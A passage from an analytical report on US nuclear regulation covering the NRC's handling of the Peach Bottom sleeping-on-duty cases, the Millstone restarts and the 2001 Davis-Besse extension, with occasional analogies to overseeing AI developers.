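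In October 1988 the NRC staff accepted the plan, and carrying it out became the essential condition for restart. The company had therefore largely written the standard it would have to meet, although the NRC had made it rewrite the first version. The NRC and the company held nine meetings where the public could comment. In early 1989 an inspection team assessed whether the plant was ready, and Commissioner James Curtiss visited in March. According to a memorandum on his visit, filed with Stello's paper, the inspectors saw no significant obstacle to restart but expected employees' attitudes to take longer to change. Curtiss was worried that four of the six new shift managers were due to move to other jobs within ten months.

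One civil servant had signed the shutdown order, but the commissioners voted on whether to lift it. They voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Commissioner Curtiss was abroad, and another commissioner abstained because he had once served on the company's board. Of the 39 operators at the plant by then, 24 had worked there at the time of the shutdown. Unit 2's outage ended on 22 May and Unit 3's on 11 December.

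GAO examined the restart at Congress's request and reported in May 1989 that the NRC's actions appeared reasonable. But it criticized the NRC for having no set criteria for what either the agency or the company had to do after a shutdown. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, had told the Senate in 1988 that the agency determined the necessary corrections plant by plant. GAO recommended four minimum requirements for every restart: an approved plan, inspections to check that the company had carried it out, an independent review of the NRC's work, and public participation. The NRC adopted guidelines containing all four in March 1990. As of 2004, it still had no such guidelines for deciding whether to shut a plant down.

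### Who paid

In August 1988 the NRC proposed to fine Philadelphia Electric $1.25 million, then the largest fine in the agency's history. It also fined 33 present and former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*, the NRC had never fined individual operators before.

The NRC staff considered revoking the operators' licences but decided against it, because the operators had retrained, most had admitted their own part when they could have blamed their managers, and the staff thought their experience was valuable for safety. The staff also put a large share of the responsibility on the managers, who had allowed such a climate to develop. It still fined the operators, to make clear that each answered personally to the NRC. The shift superintendents had already lost their licences because the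 company had removed them from licensed work.

The Los Angeles Times put the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million for plant modifications, replacement electricity and the company's share of the fine, which was small by comparison. The company could not easily pass these costs on to customers. In July 1987 it told the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987), which regulates the state's electricity prices, that it would not charge customers for replacement power needed solely because of the NRC's order. The commission had calculated that cost at nearly $5.9 million for April 1987 alone. The loss of income from a closed plant was therefore a far stronger penalty than any fine the NRC had imposed, though the NRC had ordered the shutdown for safety, not as a punishment.

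### The sleeping guards of 2007

On 27 March 2007 the NRC received a report that security guards at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty. Exelon now operated the plant, and the guards worked for a contractor, Wackenhut. They spent part of each shift in a "ready room", waiting to respond to an attack. A month later the NRC referred the report to Exelon, which interviewed people and replied that it could not substantiate the concerns. On 22 August the NRC accepted that answer.

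Meanwhile, one of the guards had been filming his colleagues. The New York television station WCBS told the NRC about the videos on 10 September. The videos showed ten guards apparently asleep or otherwise inattentive on four dates between March and August, three of them after the NRC had received the first report. Exelon suspended the access of the guard who made the videos, citing "trustworthiness concerns" and breaches of procedure.

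The NRC sent a team to the plant on 21 September and later recorded Exelon's corrective measures in a confirmatory action letter. Both reactors kept running. In February 2008 the NRC classed the matter as White, the second-lowest of its four grades of significance. In January 2009 it proposed a $65,000 fine and gave Exelon credit for prompt corrections (World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations*), although the Union of Concerned Scientists later wrote that the NRC did not fine the company. Exelon said it would pay, according to Fox News' *Sleeping guards lead to 65G fine for nuclear plant operator*. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected in *With Small Fine, NRC Doesn't Rise To Hold EXELON Accountable* that the fine probably would not even cover the cost of the NRC's investigation.

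Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the 1987 and 2007 cases were the same because in both, people slept on duty over a long period while managers knew and tolerated it. He concludes that the NRC must have been too harsh in 1987 or too lenient in 2007. The NRC says the guards' sleeping did less harm. In the inspection reports that the NRC (2008) sent to the Senate, inspectors noted that the guards in the ready room had no surveillance duties. Each guard carried two communication devices, received a radio call every 15 or 30 minutes, and could reach their position with time to spare. Other guards would have met an attacker first. The NRC (2007) told the public that security at the plant was "not significantly degraded".

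Parts of this explanation are weak. A second inspection in November 2007 found that the plant had fewer available responders than required when several guards were inattentive at once. Five had been inattentive together on 12 March. The radio calls came at fixed intervals, so a guard could have woken for each one, and the inspectors suggested making the timing random. The NRC also withheld its analysis of the finding's significance for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check it.

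The four points behind the 1987 decision do not clearly distinguish the two cases either. The sleeping in 2007 lasted about as long as in 1987, the videos were better corroboration than most testimony, and at least two of the contractor's supervisors knew about it. The clearest difference is how many people were involved. In 1987 the NRC fined 33 of the plant's 36 licensed operators, while the 2007 videos showed members of only one of four security teams.

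That difference affected what the company could do without stopping the reactors. By 25 September 2007, Exelon had taken the entire team off duty and put a supervisor in the ready room around the clock. Philadelphia Electric could not have replaced nearly all its operators in two weeks, and it had already fallen behind in training new ones. A running reactor also needs alert operators at all times, whereas the guards in the ready room are needed only if someone attacks the plant. These are good reasons for not ordering a shutdown in 2007, stronger than the NRC's claim that security had barely suffered.

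They do not explain why the NRC took so long to find out in 2007. In 1987 it had its own inspectors in the control room the day after the call. In 2007 it let Exelon investigate its own guards, and more than five months passed before a television station told the NRC about the videos. The NRC's own review, published in February 2008, recommended changes to how it inspects plants and handles allegations.

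## Who stopped the Millstone reactors, and who decided when they could restart?

Northeast Utilities, which operated the Millstone plant in Connecticut, stopped all three of the plant's reactors itself between November 1995 and March 1996. No NRC order required it to, although people often say that the NRC shut the plant down. The NRC's main power was to withhold permission to restart. The company took more than two years to get that permission for Unit 3 and more than three for Unit 2.

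| Reactor | Stopped | Immediate reason | NRC approval to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 4 November 1995 | Planned refuelling | Never |
| Unit 2 | 20 February 1996 | Debris could have clogged valves in the emergency cooling system | 29 April 1999 |
| Unit 3 | 30 March 1996 | Valves meant to seal the containment did not meet NRC requirements | 15 June 1998, with final staff approval on 29 June |

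### Three shutdowns without an order

In an order dated 14 August 1996, the NRC described how each of the three reactors had stopped. Its chairman, Shirley Jackson (1996), sent the order to Connecticut's members of Congress. All three reactors were already shut down by that date. Unit 1 had stopped for a refuelling outage that the company expected to last 50 days.

The problem at Unit 2 was the emergency cooling. If a pipe breaks, pumps inject water into the reactor at high pressure and later reuse water that has collected at the bottom of the containment. The company realised that debris in this water could clog the valves, so it declared both of the unit's redundant injection systems out of service.

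Unit 3 was running at full power on 7 March 1996, when the NRC asked the company how it would make sure that the reactor complied with its licence. The NRC had found fewer design faults there than at the other two units, but a special inspection then found faults similar to theirs. On 30 March the company shut Unit 3 down because of a fault in the containment valves. It soon discovered that the stress calculations for some emergency pipes had not properly allowed for high temperatures. Both faults had existed since the reactor first operated more than ten years earlier. In 1979 the NRC had ordered five plants into cold shutdown over an error in pipe-stress calculations, but Unit 3 was already shut down when the company discovered its error.

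GAO wrote in 1997 that operators who stop a plant for safety reasons usually do so after "substantial involvement by NRC". The company stopped Unit 3, for example, during an NRC inspection.

### George Galatis's complaint

At Unit 1, workers had been moving the whole core into the cooled pool for used fuel too soon after stopping the reactor, while the fuel was hotter than the cooling calculations allowed for. The unit's safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design and how it would cope with accidents, was based on a longer delay. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, objected inside the company and then went to the NRC.

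On 21 August 1995 Galatis and a campaign group, We the People, petitioned the NRC to shut Unit 1 down. The reactor ran for another 75 days, until its planned refuelling. That autumn NRC investigators found potential violations in the refuelling practices and the cooling of the pool. By the start of January 1996 the Inspector General had reported on Galatis's allegations, according to an archive entry released by the NRC (2024).

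On 13 December 1995 the NRC required the company to explain how it would run Unit 1 in line with its licence, the agency's rules and the safety analysis report. The outage, planned for 50 days, now had no fixed end. The petition was still unresolved in April 1999, when the NRC (1999) expected to issue a final decision "soon".

In February 1996 the company finished its own report on why Unit 1's safety analysis report contained so many errors. The company blamed mistakes in the original document and managers' repeated failure to correct known weaknesses, and warned that its other reactors might have the same problems. The NRC cited this report when it sent similar letters about Unit 2 in March and Unit 3 in April.

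### From the watch list to a Commission vote

The NRC's senior managers met twice a year to decide which plants to put on a watch list. In January 1996 they put Millstone in Category 2, for plants that had weaknesses but could still operate. The staff left it there at a briefing on 25 June, but three days later the commissioners moved it to Category 3, for plants that had to stay shut until the operator showed substantial improvement. Only the commissioners could authorise a Category 3 plant to restart, and Millstone's units were the only ones in the country with that status, according to the NRC (1996).

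Meanwhile, the company's list of faults was growing. In mid-June it had 881 entries, of which the company planned to correct 378 before restarting Unit 3. By 2 July it had 1,187, with 597 to correct before restart. Many were errors in documents, but the NRC also described physical faults. At Units 2 and 3, workers had left plastic shipping plugs in instruments where the manufacturer required steel ones. At Unit 2, an undocumented change had left a pipe running outdoors, where it froze and disabled both of the unit's service water systems.

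The company had a programme to find and correct such faults. William Russell, the head of the NRC's reactor office, decided the programme was not enough, because the company had known of serious weaknesses in its internal oversight since 1991 and had not fixed them. NRC staff met the company on 12 August, the company sent written commitments the next day, and on 14 August Russell made them binding in a confirmatory order. An independent team had to check the company's corrections at each unit "to the satisfaction of the NRC" before that unit could restart.

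The company also agreed not to start any reactor without the commissioners' approval. It had little to gain from demanding a hearing instead, because even if it had won, it would still have had to correct hundreds of faults before the reactors were ready to run.

### A contractor chosen and paid by the company

Northeast Utilities chose and paid the engineering company Sargent & Lundy to check its work on Unit 3. Members of the public told the NRC that a firm earning much of its income from the nuclear industry might be biased towards its client. The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997), set up by Connecticut's legislature, also raised concerns about the selection. The council was not wholly independent itself, since one of its 14 members was a vice-president of Northeast Utilities. AI developers raise the same concern about bias when they choose and pay their own outside evaluators.

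Taylor (1997), in *Millstone Restart Review Process*, replied that it was difficult in practice to find a competent firm that had never worked with the company. Taylor was then the NRC's Executive Director. Instead of choosing the contractor itself, the NRC set conditions on the company's choice. Callan (1998), in *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*, described them to the commissioners after succeeding Taylor:

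- Neither Sargent & Lundy nor its pension plan could directly own the company's shares or bonds.
- NRC staff interviewed every specialist on the team about financial interests and earlier work on Unit 3.
- The firm could not seek other work from Northeast Utilities during the contract or for 12 months afterwards.
- The NRC monitored all but administrative contact between the firm and the company, and most of it had to be in writing.
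- The firm sent its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, and posted them online two working days later.

The company proposed the firm in December 1996, and the NRC gave its final approval in August 1997. The rules on contact also slowed the work. Callan called the exchange of technical information "time consuming and inefficient", because the firm often had to write several times before the company understood the request.

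The company had reviewed 88 systems that mattered for safety or risk. Sargent & Lundy examined 15 of them in depth, including every design change since the reactor received its licence. It also checked the most important characteristics of 22 systems that would limit the effects of an accident, and about 300 changes to items such as procedures, drawings and instrument settings. The NRC, not the company, chose which systems went into the sample, and it let the state council pick two groups, which together contained 11 of the 88 systems.

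The NRC graded the findings by seriousness. A Level 1 fault would stop a whole safety system from working, and a Level 2 fault would disable one of its redundant halves. A Level 3 fault meant that the system broke its design or licence requirements but would still have worked. Level 4 covered minor slips, such as arithmetic errors that did not change a result. By 21 May 1998 Sargent & Lundy had reported 580 findings at Level 4, 18 at Level 3 and none at Level 1 or 2.

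Callan concluded that the company's own review had been effective, but he acknowledged that similar faults probably remained in systems nobody had sampled. He expected those faults to be minor too. A sample of 15 gives only moderate support for that expectation. If five of the 88 systems had contained a serious fault, a random sample of 15 would have missed all five about 38% of the time. The actual check was stronger than a random sample because the NRC favoured systems that mattered for risk, and the other parts of the review extended beyond those 15 systems.

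NRC inspectors also examined one system that the contractor had reviewed and another that it had not. They spent about 12,000 hours on this and related inspections, compared with the contractor's 160,000. They raised the possibility that trapped air could disable pumps that inject water into the reactor. The company eventually satisfied the NRC that this would not happen, but in response to the concern it reviewed how about 25 more systems would work together. Even with a large outside review, the NRC still needed engineers who could find problems on their own.

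### Employees who raised concerns

Galatis was one of many Millstone employees who had gone to the NRC. The agency received an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant, according to its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996). In December 1995 the NRC's Executive Director set up a group to review ten years of these allegations. The group concluded that most had little significance for safety but a few mattered, and that managers had not tolerated dissent. The NRC (1996) published these conclusions on 24 October 1996. The company's own studies had reported similar problems since 1991.

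The group also found that NRC staff had tended to see allegations as a burden that distracted them from more important work, and had reacted too weakly when employees said that managers were punishing them. This helps explain why the NRC was slow with Galatis. A regulator that handles 42 complaints a year from one plant, most of them minor, can easily treat the serious ones as minor too.

On the day it published these conclusions, the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for dealing with safety concerns and protecting the employees who raised them. The company also had to hire an outside organisation, subject to NRC approval, to oversee the plan. That organisation, Little Harbor Consultants, could audit the company's investigations, survey the workforce and look into alleged harassment. An employee who would not take a concern to the company or the NRC could give it to the consultants,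 who had to pass it on to the NRC. The oversight was to last until the company showed by its performance that it had corrected the problem.

Attitudes toward employee concerns were hard to verify. According to the NRC's *Commission Concurs With Staff on Three Millstone Restart Issues* (1998), the commissioners agreed with their staff in May 1998 that the company had made adequate progress on employee concerns, subject to conditions. They also told the staff to look into a company document called Focus 98, in which managers had used the phrase "isolate cynics".

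### Getting permission to run again

In November 1996 the NRC created a separate office for Millstone, and the office's director led a restart panel. The panel used the restart guidelines the NRC had adopted after GAO's audit of Peach Bottom. It drew up a list of 83 significant items for Unit 3, and the company had to submit evidence on each.

In April 1998 a team of 14 inspectors spent two weeks assessing whether Unit 3 was ready to restart. They found two valves out of position and weaknesses in how operators had handled the plant's first heat-up. Maintenance staff were completing only 54% of work orders on schedule. The inspectors still judged the plant fit to restart once the company made certain corrections. The NRC therefore required adequate performance and a ranked list of the remaining faults, but did not require the company to clear its whole backlog.

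All four commissioners approved the restart, as the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998) shows. They announced the decision on 15 June 1998, about 26 months after the reactor had stopped, and left it to Callan to confirm that the company had finished the remaining work, which he did on 29 June. The company then had to raise power in stages, pausing at about 30, 50, 75 and 90% to discuss its results with the NRC. Inspectors watched the control room 24 hours a day during the key phases, according to the NRC (1998).

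According to *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998), the commissioners also wanted Little Harbor's oversight to end as soon as feasible. They planned another inspection within a year to see whether the company was still correcting its faults. By then the reactor would be earning money again, and the NRC could no longer pressure the company by delaying the restart.

Unit 2 got approval to restart on 29 April 1999, after 38 months shut down. It could not start immediately, because two days earlier a Connecticut judge had temporarily blocked the restart at the request of Fish Unlimited, an environmental group worried about the winter flounder in Niantic Bay. The company had decided in July 1998 to close Unit 1 permanently.

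In December 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million for violations at the three units. The shutdown cost far more. GAO quoted NRC estimates that an idle plant cost its operator $249,000 to $310,000 a day in operating expenses and replacement electricity. At those rates, the 807 days between Unit 3's shutdown and the commissioners' decision cost $201 million to $250 million, and the fine equaled about a week of those costs. Repairs at Millstone added several hundred million dollars.

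### How the NRC let problem plants decline

In May 1997, with all three reactors still shut down, GAO reported to Congress on Millstone and two other troubled plants, Salem in New Jersey and Cooper in Nebraska. It found that the NRC had known about serious problems at each plant for years but had made the operators fix them only after the plants had shut down. Since 1991, NRC managers had discussed whether to put Millstone on the agency's watch list. Over 11 years, 41 plants had been on the list, 37% of all plants in the country, and many had stayed there for years.

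GAO traced the delay partly to the NRC's confidence in backup systems. Officials believed that a plant with many faults could still be safe because every reactor has several ways to cool its core. Inspectors had no precise definition of safety to apply, and several told GAO that they could not easily tell a safe plant from an unsafe one.

Operators' promises also strongly influenced the NRC. GAO quoted the Inspector General's finding that Millstone's reorganisations and new programmes had "lulled the NRC staff into allowing an excessive amount of time" for improvement. The company would announce an ambitious plan, and the NRC would take a year or two to find out whether it had worked.

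In May 1993, workers at Millstone found a leaking valve in a high-pressure steam line. To avoid a shutdown, they tried about 30 times over 74 days to seal it while the reactor ran, and made the leak so much worse that the reactor had to stop. The NRC's senior resident inspector had recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled him because they saw no basis for one in the rules. A former Executive Director told GAO that he would have ordered an immediate shutdown if he had known. The NRC later fined the company $237,500, which was less than one day's shutdown would have cost at the rates GAO quoted. Even if the company had expected the fine, it had a financial reason to keep the reactor running.

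Jackson, who had become chairman in 1995, said the NRC had been too quick to stop inspecting plants against their original designs. After Millstone, the NRC required the operators of all 110 licensed reactors to certify that they were maintaining the reactors in line with their approved designs.

### Press exposure and control over restarts

Critics of the NRC can argue that it acted on Millstone only when the press embarrassed it. Time magazine put Galatis's complaint on the cover of its issue dated 4 March 1996. Three days later the NRC sent its letters about Units 2 and 3, and by the end of June the commissioners had taken over the restart decision.

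The dates support only part of this argument. The NRC had sent its letter about Unit 1, set up its review of employee concerns and put Millstone on the watch list before the story appeared. The March letters also had another explanation, because Unit 2 had stopped on 20 February and the company had admitted two days later that its other reactors might share Unit 1's problems. Press attention may well have made the commissioners stricter than their staff in June. But the NRC had begun to act after an employee petitioned it, and its inspectors had not recognised how far Millstone had departed from its design. It is hard to dispute the Connecticut council's judgement that the NRC must share responsibility with the company for letting the problems continue.

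Once the reactors were down, the NRC was much more effective. It kept a plant shut until the operator had corrected the faults, a strategy that GAO called effective but sometimes far too late. The company had promised improvements for years. With no electricity to sell, it had its staff work about 700,000 hours reviewing Unit 3 alone, and it made 223 changes to the plant's equipment or systems.

The NRC also seems to have treated the same faults as more serious once a plant had stopped. At Salem it listed 43 technical problems that the operator had to resolve before restart, and it had known about all but five of them while the reactors were running. Once a plant was down, officials could wait for the operator to make its case for restarting, but something else had to stop the reactor first. At Millstone Unit 1, it was a planned refuelling. AI models don't stop for refuelling, so a regulator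 that could control only restarts might never get to use that power.

Controlling the restart is of little use without checking the repairs, as the Cooper plant shows. The NRC let Cooper restart after a shutdown in 1994, relying on the operator's promises and progress reports. Performance improved for several months and then fell quickly, and NRC auditors found that the operator had left many of the promised corrections undone.

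## Why did the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running in 2001?

When NRC staff began to worry about Davis-Besse in 2001, the plant was running and would have to be stopped, which the NRC had not needed to do at Millstone. The plant has a single 882-megawatt reactor on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo, Ohio. GAO found that the NRC had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it regarded the operator, FirstEnergy, as a good performer.

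### Cracks at a sister plant

The top of Davis-Besse's pressure vessel is a domed steel lid, about six inches thick, which workers unbolt for refuelling. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid and support the machinery that moves the control rods. The water below is at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch and contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. Boric acid can corrode ordinary steel, so the lid has a thin stainless steel lining on the inside.

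In February 2001, workers at Oconee 3 in South Carolina, a reactor of the same make, found small deposits of boric acid around nine of its 69 nozzles. According to the NRC (2001), tests then revealed 47 cracks. Cracks along the length of a nozzle were a familiar problem, and the NRC expected them to leak visibly long before the nozzle failed. But during repairs, workers discovered that two nozzles also had cracks running about 165 degrees around them. Ultrasonic tests had detected these cracks, but the company had mistaken them for harmless flaws. If such a crack went all the way around, the pressure could shoot the nozzle out of the reactor's lid, and coolant would escape through the hole.

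On 3 August the NRC sent a bulletin about the cracks to the operators of all 69 American reactors of this general type. Davis-Besse was one of twelve where cracks had already been found or were likely because the reactor had run long enough at high enough temperatures. The NRC asked the operators of these twelve to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. In 2002 Brian Sheron, a senior official in the NRC's reactor office, told Schaefer, a radio reporter in Cleveland, that the December date was never a regulatory requirement.

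The staff had picked 31 December for practical reasons. Hubert Bell, the NRC's Inspector General, investigated the decision in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). Staff told him that qualified inspectors and equipment were scarce, that companies needed time to plan, and that the date was the end of the year. They also knew that an unplanned shutdown would cost an operator income. The date was therefore already a compromise between safety and cost before FirstEnergy asked for more time.

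### The draft order

FirstEnergy replied on 4 September that it would inspect the nozzles at its next refuelling outage, due to begin on 30 March 2002. On 28 September NRC managers telephoned FirstEnergy to say that its reasons for waiting were not good enough. In October the staff began drafting shutdown orders for plants that would not commit to the deadline, but kept discussing the evidence with their operators.

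The threat of an order seems to have been enough to stop some reactors. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (Gunter and Lochbaum, 2002), a critical account based on internal NRC documents, credits the threat with persuading Dominion Energy to stop Surry 2 and North Anna 2 before the end of the year. The NRC let D.C. Cook 2 run until 19 January 2002 because it had been off for part of 2001 and its nozzles had spent less time at high temperature. By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only case left.

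In *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, Travers (2001) sent the commissioners the draft order. Samuel Collins, the head of the reactor office, was to sign it, and he set out his reasons in the draft. Babcock & Wilcox had designed seven operating reactors, including Davis-Besse. Recent inspections had found cracked and leaking nozzles at all six of the others, and three of those had cracks running around a tube. FirstEnergy cited its own camera inspections as evidence that its nozzles were sound, but in 2000 it had seen only 45 of the 69, because boric acid from other leaks hid the rest. It had never inspected four of the 69.

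Collins concluded that it was "highly probable" that Davis-Besse had a kind of leak its licence prohibited. Without timely inspections, he wrote, "I lack reasonable assurance that adequate protection will be maintained". The order would have required FirstEnergy to bring the reactor to cold shutdown by 31 December and keep it there until the NRC staff accepted the results of an inspection. The NRC's lawyers had no objection.

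The order would have been legally binding at once but given FirstEnergy about a month to comply. The NRC had given operators 48 hours in 1979 and Philadelphia Electric 36 hours in 1987. According to Gunter and Lochbaum, NRC managers decided on 31 October to set the December date instead of demanding an immediate stop. Sheron wrote in an e-mail on 15 November that "we could have made an argument for immediate shutdown" but that the NRC was using its discretion. The next day another manager, John Zwolinski, wrote that it would "clearly be punitive" to stop a plant that would then sit idle for a month waiting for inspection equipment. His argument was about cost, since a stopped reactor is safer whether or not anyone is ready to inspect it.

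The delay also made the order harder to defend. When the commissioners' assistants read the draft, several asked why the reactor would be safe on 31 December but not a few days later. The staff had no good answer, because they had not chosen the date on technical grounds. Bell pointed out that they didn't need one. Collins's case was that nobody had shown the nozzles to be sound, which would be as true in January as in November. But the staff kept trying to justify the date, and in doing so came to doubt their own position.

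### Eight days in November

On 21 November, William Travers, the NRC's Executive Director, sent the order to the five commissioners for their information. The staff intended to wait at least five working days before issuing it, which meant 29 November at the earliest because of Thanksgiving. Collins wrote in a covering memorandum that the staff were still open to new information that might justify letting the plant run past December.

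Around 27 November, Collins told a senior manager to call FirstEnergy's president. The manager said a shutdown order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it.

GAO dates the company's offer to the following day, when FirstEnergy formally made its commitments at a public meeting in Rockville, Maryland. According to the Inspector General, the NRC staff received a list of them on the afternoon of the call. The NRC's index of documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, *FOIA/PA-2002-0229* (2002), supports the earlier date because it lists a file memorandum of 27 November about receiving a draft letter with the company's commitments.

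Some of the terms probably predated the call. NRC staff were discussing a lower operating temperature by e-mail on 26 November. A memorandum of 21 November records that FirstEnergy's president had told Collins the plant would be better placed to shut down in February, when replacement fuel would be available. The call may have completed a bargain the two sides had already begun to work out.

After the public meeting, an associate director of the reactor office gathered between 12 and 16 NRC staff for several hours to discuss the offer. They first voted on whether to accept it or go ahead with the order, and three people voted for the order. For the second vote, the associate director asked only whether anyone thought that a nozzle would shoot out, or that some other serious event would occur, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely and that no significant safety concern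 ruled out running the reactor until then.

Collins had left before the votes. The next day he spoke to the three who had favoured the order, who said they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent. He then decided to let the reactor run until 16 February and told the commissioners that the staff and the company had reached an acceptable resolution. On 30 November the staff briefed the commissioners' assistants. The staff acknowledged that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the five safety principles in the NRC's guidance, but said the plant could operate safely until the agreed date. The NRC accepted the offer in a letter dated 4 December.

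The NRC may not have needed an order to stop the plant. FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General about a conversation with Collins shortly before 21 November. The president had told Collins that the company would shut down voluntarily before the end of the year if the staff remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call from the NRC would be enough. The president gave this account after the corrosion was discovered, when the company had reason to appear cooperative. But Collins confirmed the offer, even though the offer made his own decision harder to defend. When the NRC did call, it asked what FirstEnergy could do to avoid the order.

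### What FirstEnergy offered

FirstEnergy promised to begin refuelling by 16 February, inspect every nozzle then, run the reactor slightly cooler until that date, put off maintenance on important safety systems so they stayed available, and provide extra training and "dedicated personnel" for emergencies. The NRC had wanted the full inspection all along, so only the other four promises were concessions.

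The reactor's hottest coolant would drop from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit. Cracks of this type grow more slowly at lower temperatures, and FirstEnergy estimated that the change would slow their growth by 16%. On 27 November Richard Barrett, an NRC official, used this estimate to compare the possible shutdown dates. He counted one month's growth at 605 degrees as one unit and started counting around the beginning of December. The table gives his figures, plus one row calculated by the same method to separate the effect of temperature from that of the date.

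| Shutdown date | Coolant temperature | Crack growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 605°F | 1 unit |
| 16 February | 598°F | 2.1 units |
| 16 February (added) | 605°F | 2.5 units |
| 31 March | 605°F | 4 units |

Barrett called the result "a pretty good compromise". It avoided 1.9 units of growth compared with FirstEnergy's original plan, 1.5 from stopping earlier and only 0.4 from the cooler water. It allowed about twice as much growth as the NRC's own deadline would have.

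Allen Hiser, an NRC engineer, calculated that the cooler water would reduce a crack's growth over two months by less than 2 degrees of the tube's circumference. The worst cracks at Oconee had spanned about 165 degrees. One NRC official told GAO that such a small temperature change over seven weeks would hardly affect the cracks, and considered the company's measures "window dressing". The Inspector General found that some staff thought the benefits of the earlier date and the lower temperature were intuitive, while others, including senior managers, doubted that they had any significant value.

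Hiser's figure also supports the NRC's decision. If the 16% reduction slowed crack growth by about 0.8 degrees a month, as he calculated, cracks were growing by roughly 5 degrees a month at the old temperature. Seven more weeks would have lengthened a crack by about 8 degrees, which would matter only if the crack was already close to breaking the tube. The staff therefore had reason to think a few weeks would make little difference, even without the cooler water.

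The dedicated operator seemed more valuable. If a nozzle came out, emergency pumps would draw water from a large outdoor tank to replace the lost coolant. Before the tank ran dry, someone would have to switch the pumps to the water collecting at the bottom of the containment. In the plant's own risk studies, failure to do this accounted for 80% of the risk of core damage. FirstEnergy claimed that dedicating one person to the task would cut the risk of core damage after a nozzle failure by 17%. According to GAO, NRC staff thought this measure significantly reduced the risk.

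In December the NRC's resident inspectors learned that FirstEnergy did not plan to add an operator. Instead, each day the company would brief one of its unlicensed operators on the task, who would keep other duties and go on rounds of the plant. Gareth Parry, an NRC risk analyst, wrote that the whole control room crew would already be concentrating on the switch, so the most this person could add was "another pair of eyes". Other staff replied that the briefing and a checklist would still reduce mistakes.

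The NRC and FirstEnergy eventually agreed on what the commitment meant, but the Inspector General found no sign that the staff had revised their risk analysis afterwards. An AI developer facing a shutdown might offer to limit how customers use its model or to monitor the model more closely. A regulator could make the same mistake by dropping its order before checking what those promises meant.

Putting off maintenance had a modest benefit, because a pump that has been taken apart can't cool a reactor. Gunter and Lochbaum object that the NRC had often let operators do such work on running reactors, on the grounds that it did not reduce safety. That is a fair criticism of the NRC's consistency, but it doesn't show that postponing the work for a few weeks was useless.

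FirstEnergy's biggest concession was to start the outage six weeks earlier than planned, which still left the reactor running for nearly seven weeks past the NRC's deadline. FirstEnergy said it could not start any earlier because its new fuel would not arrive in time. The inspection the NRC wanted did not require new fuel, but waiting for the fuel let the company inspect and refuel in one shutdown and avoid paying for two.

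### The hole in the lid

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002, as agreed. Inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Nine ran lengthwise and went through the nozzle wall, so coolant had been leaking. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it was 1.18 inches long and had not gone through the wall.

During the repairs, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid. On 7 March they found a cavity beside one of the nozzles, about 5 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide. Acid had eaten through all six inches of steel, and only the stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, was holding back the coolant. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to prevent core damage.

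In May 2004 the NRC released a preliminary estimate that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after 16 February, but warned that the figures were very uncertain. FirstEnergy had originally planned to run the reactor for six weeks past that date, which would have left a margin of little more than two weeks at the low end of the estimate.

The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, so most of the damage existed before anyone drafted an order. An inspection in December would almost certainly have found a large cavity too. The extension let the reactor run at full pressure for nearly seven more weeks with that cavity in its lid.

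The staff who accepted the bargain were thinking about nozzles breaking off. One NRC engineer told the Inspector General that corrosion of the lid "was not on the radar screen". Sheron said the NRC would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the corrosion. But others at the NRC had seen signs of trouble. According to GAO, inspectors at the plant knew that boric acid was repeatedly clogging air filters and coolers. A FirstEnergy official also said he had shown one of them photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid in 2000. The inspector did not remember the photographs and said they would not have worried him at the time.

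Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. As at Millstone, the NRC was much stricter once the reactor was down. It set up a special panel with a list of problems that FirstEnergy had to resolve. FirstEnergy replaced the lid and the plant's management before the NRC approved a restart in March 2004. The NRC also required outside assessments of the plant's attitude to safety every year for five years. FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on repairs, other work and replacement electricity.

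Replacement electricity for a routine 42-day refuelling outage at the plant had cost about $23 million. At that rate, leaving the reactor idle from 31 December to 16 February would have cost about $26 million. Shutting down in December would not have saved FirstEnergy the $640 million, because the lid was already ruined.

### The argument over motive

The Union of Concerned Scientists complained about the NRC's oversight, and the Inspector General opened an inquiry. He concluded in his report of 30 December 2002 that the staff had allowed the extension largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio congressman, said that the NRC and the company had put profits above public safety, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

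There is plenty of evidence that NRC officials considered the company's costs. FirstEnergy had told them how expensive it would be to shut down for an inspection and then again a few months later to refuel. One senior official told the Inspector General that the staff had considered how much FirstEnergy would lose, particularly if an inspection found no cracks. The index of released documents lists a staff e-mail titled "Davis-Besse Shutdown Costs", dated 5 November, when the order was being drafted. Collins said that it was appropriate to consider the "business case" as long as the plant remained safe. One of the NRC's formal goals at the time was to reduce unnecessary burdens on operators.

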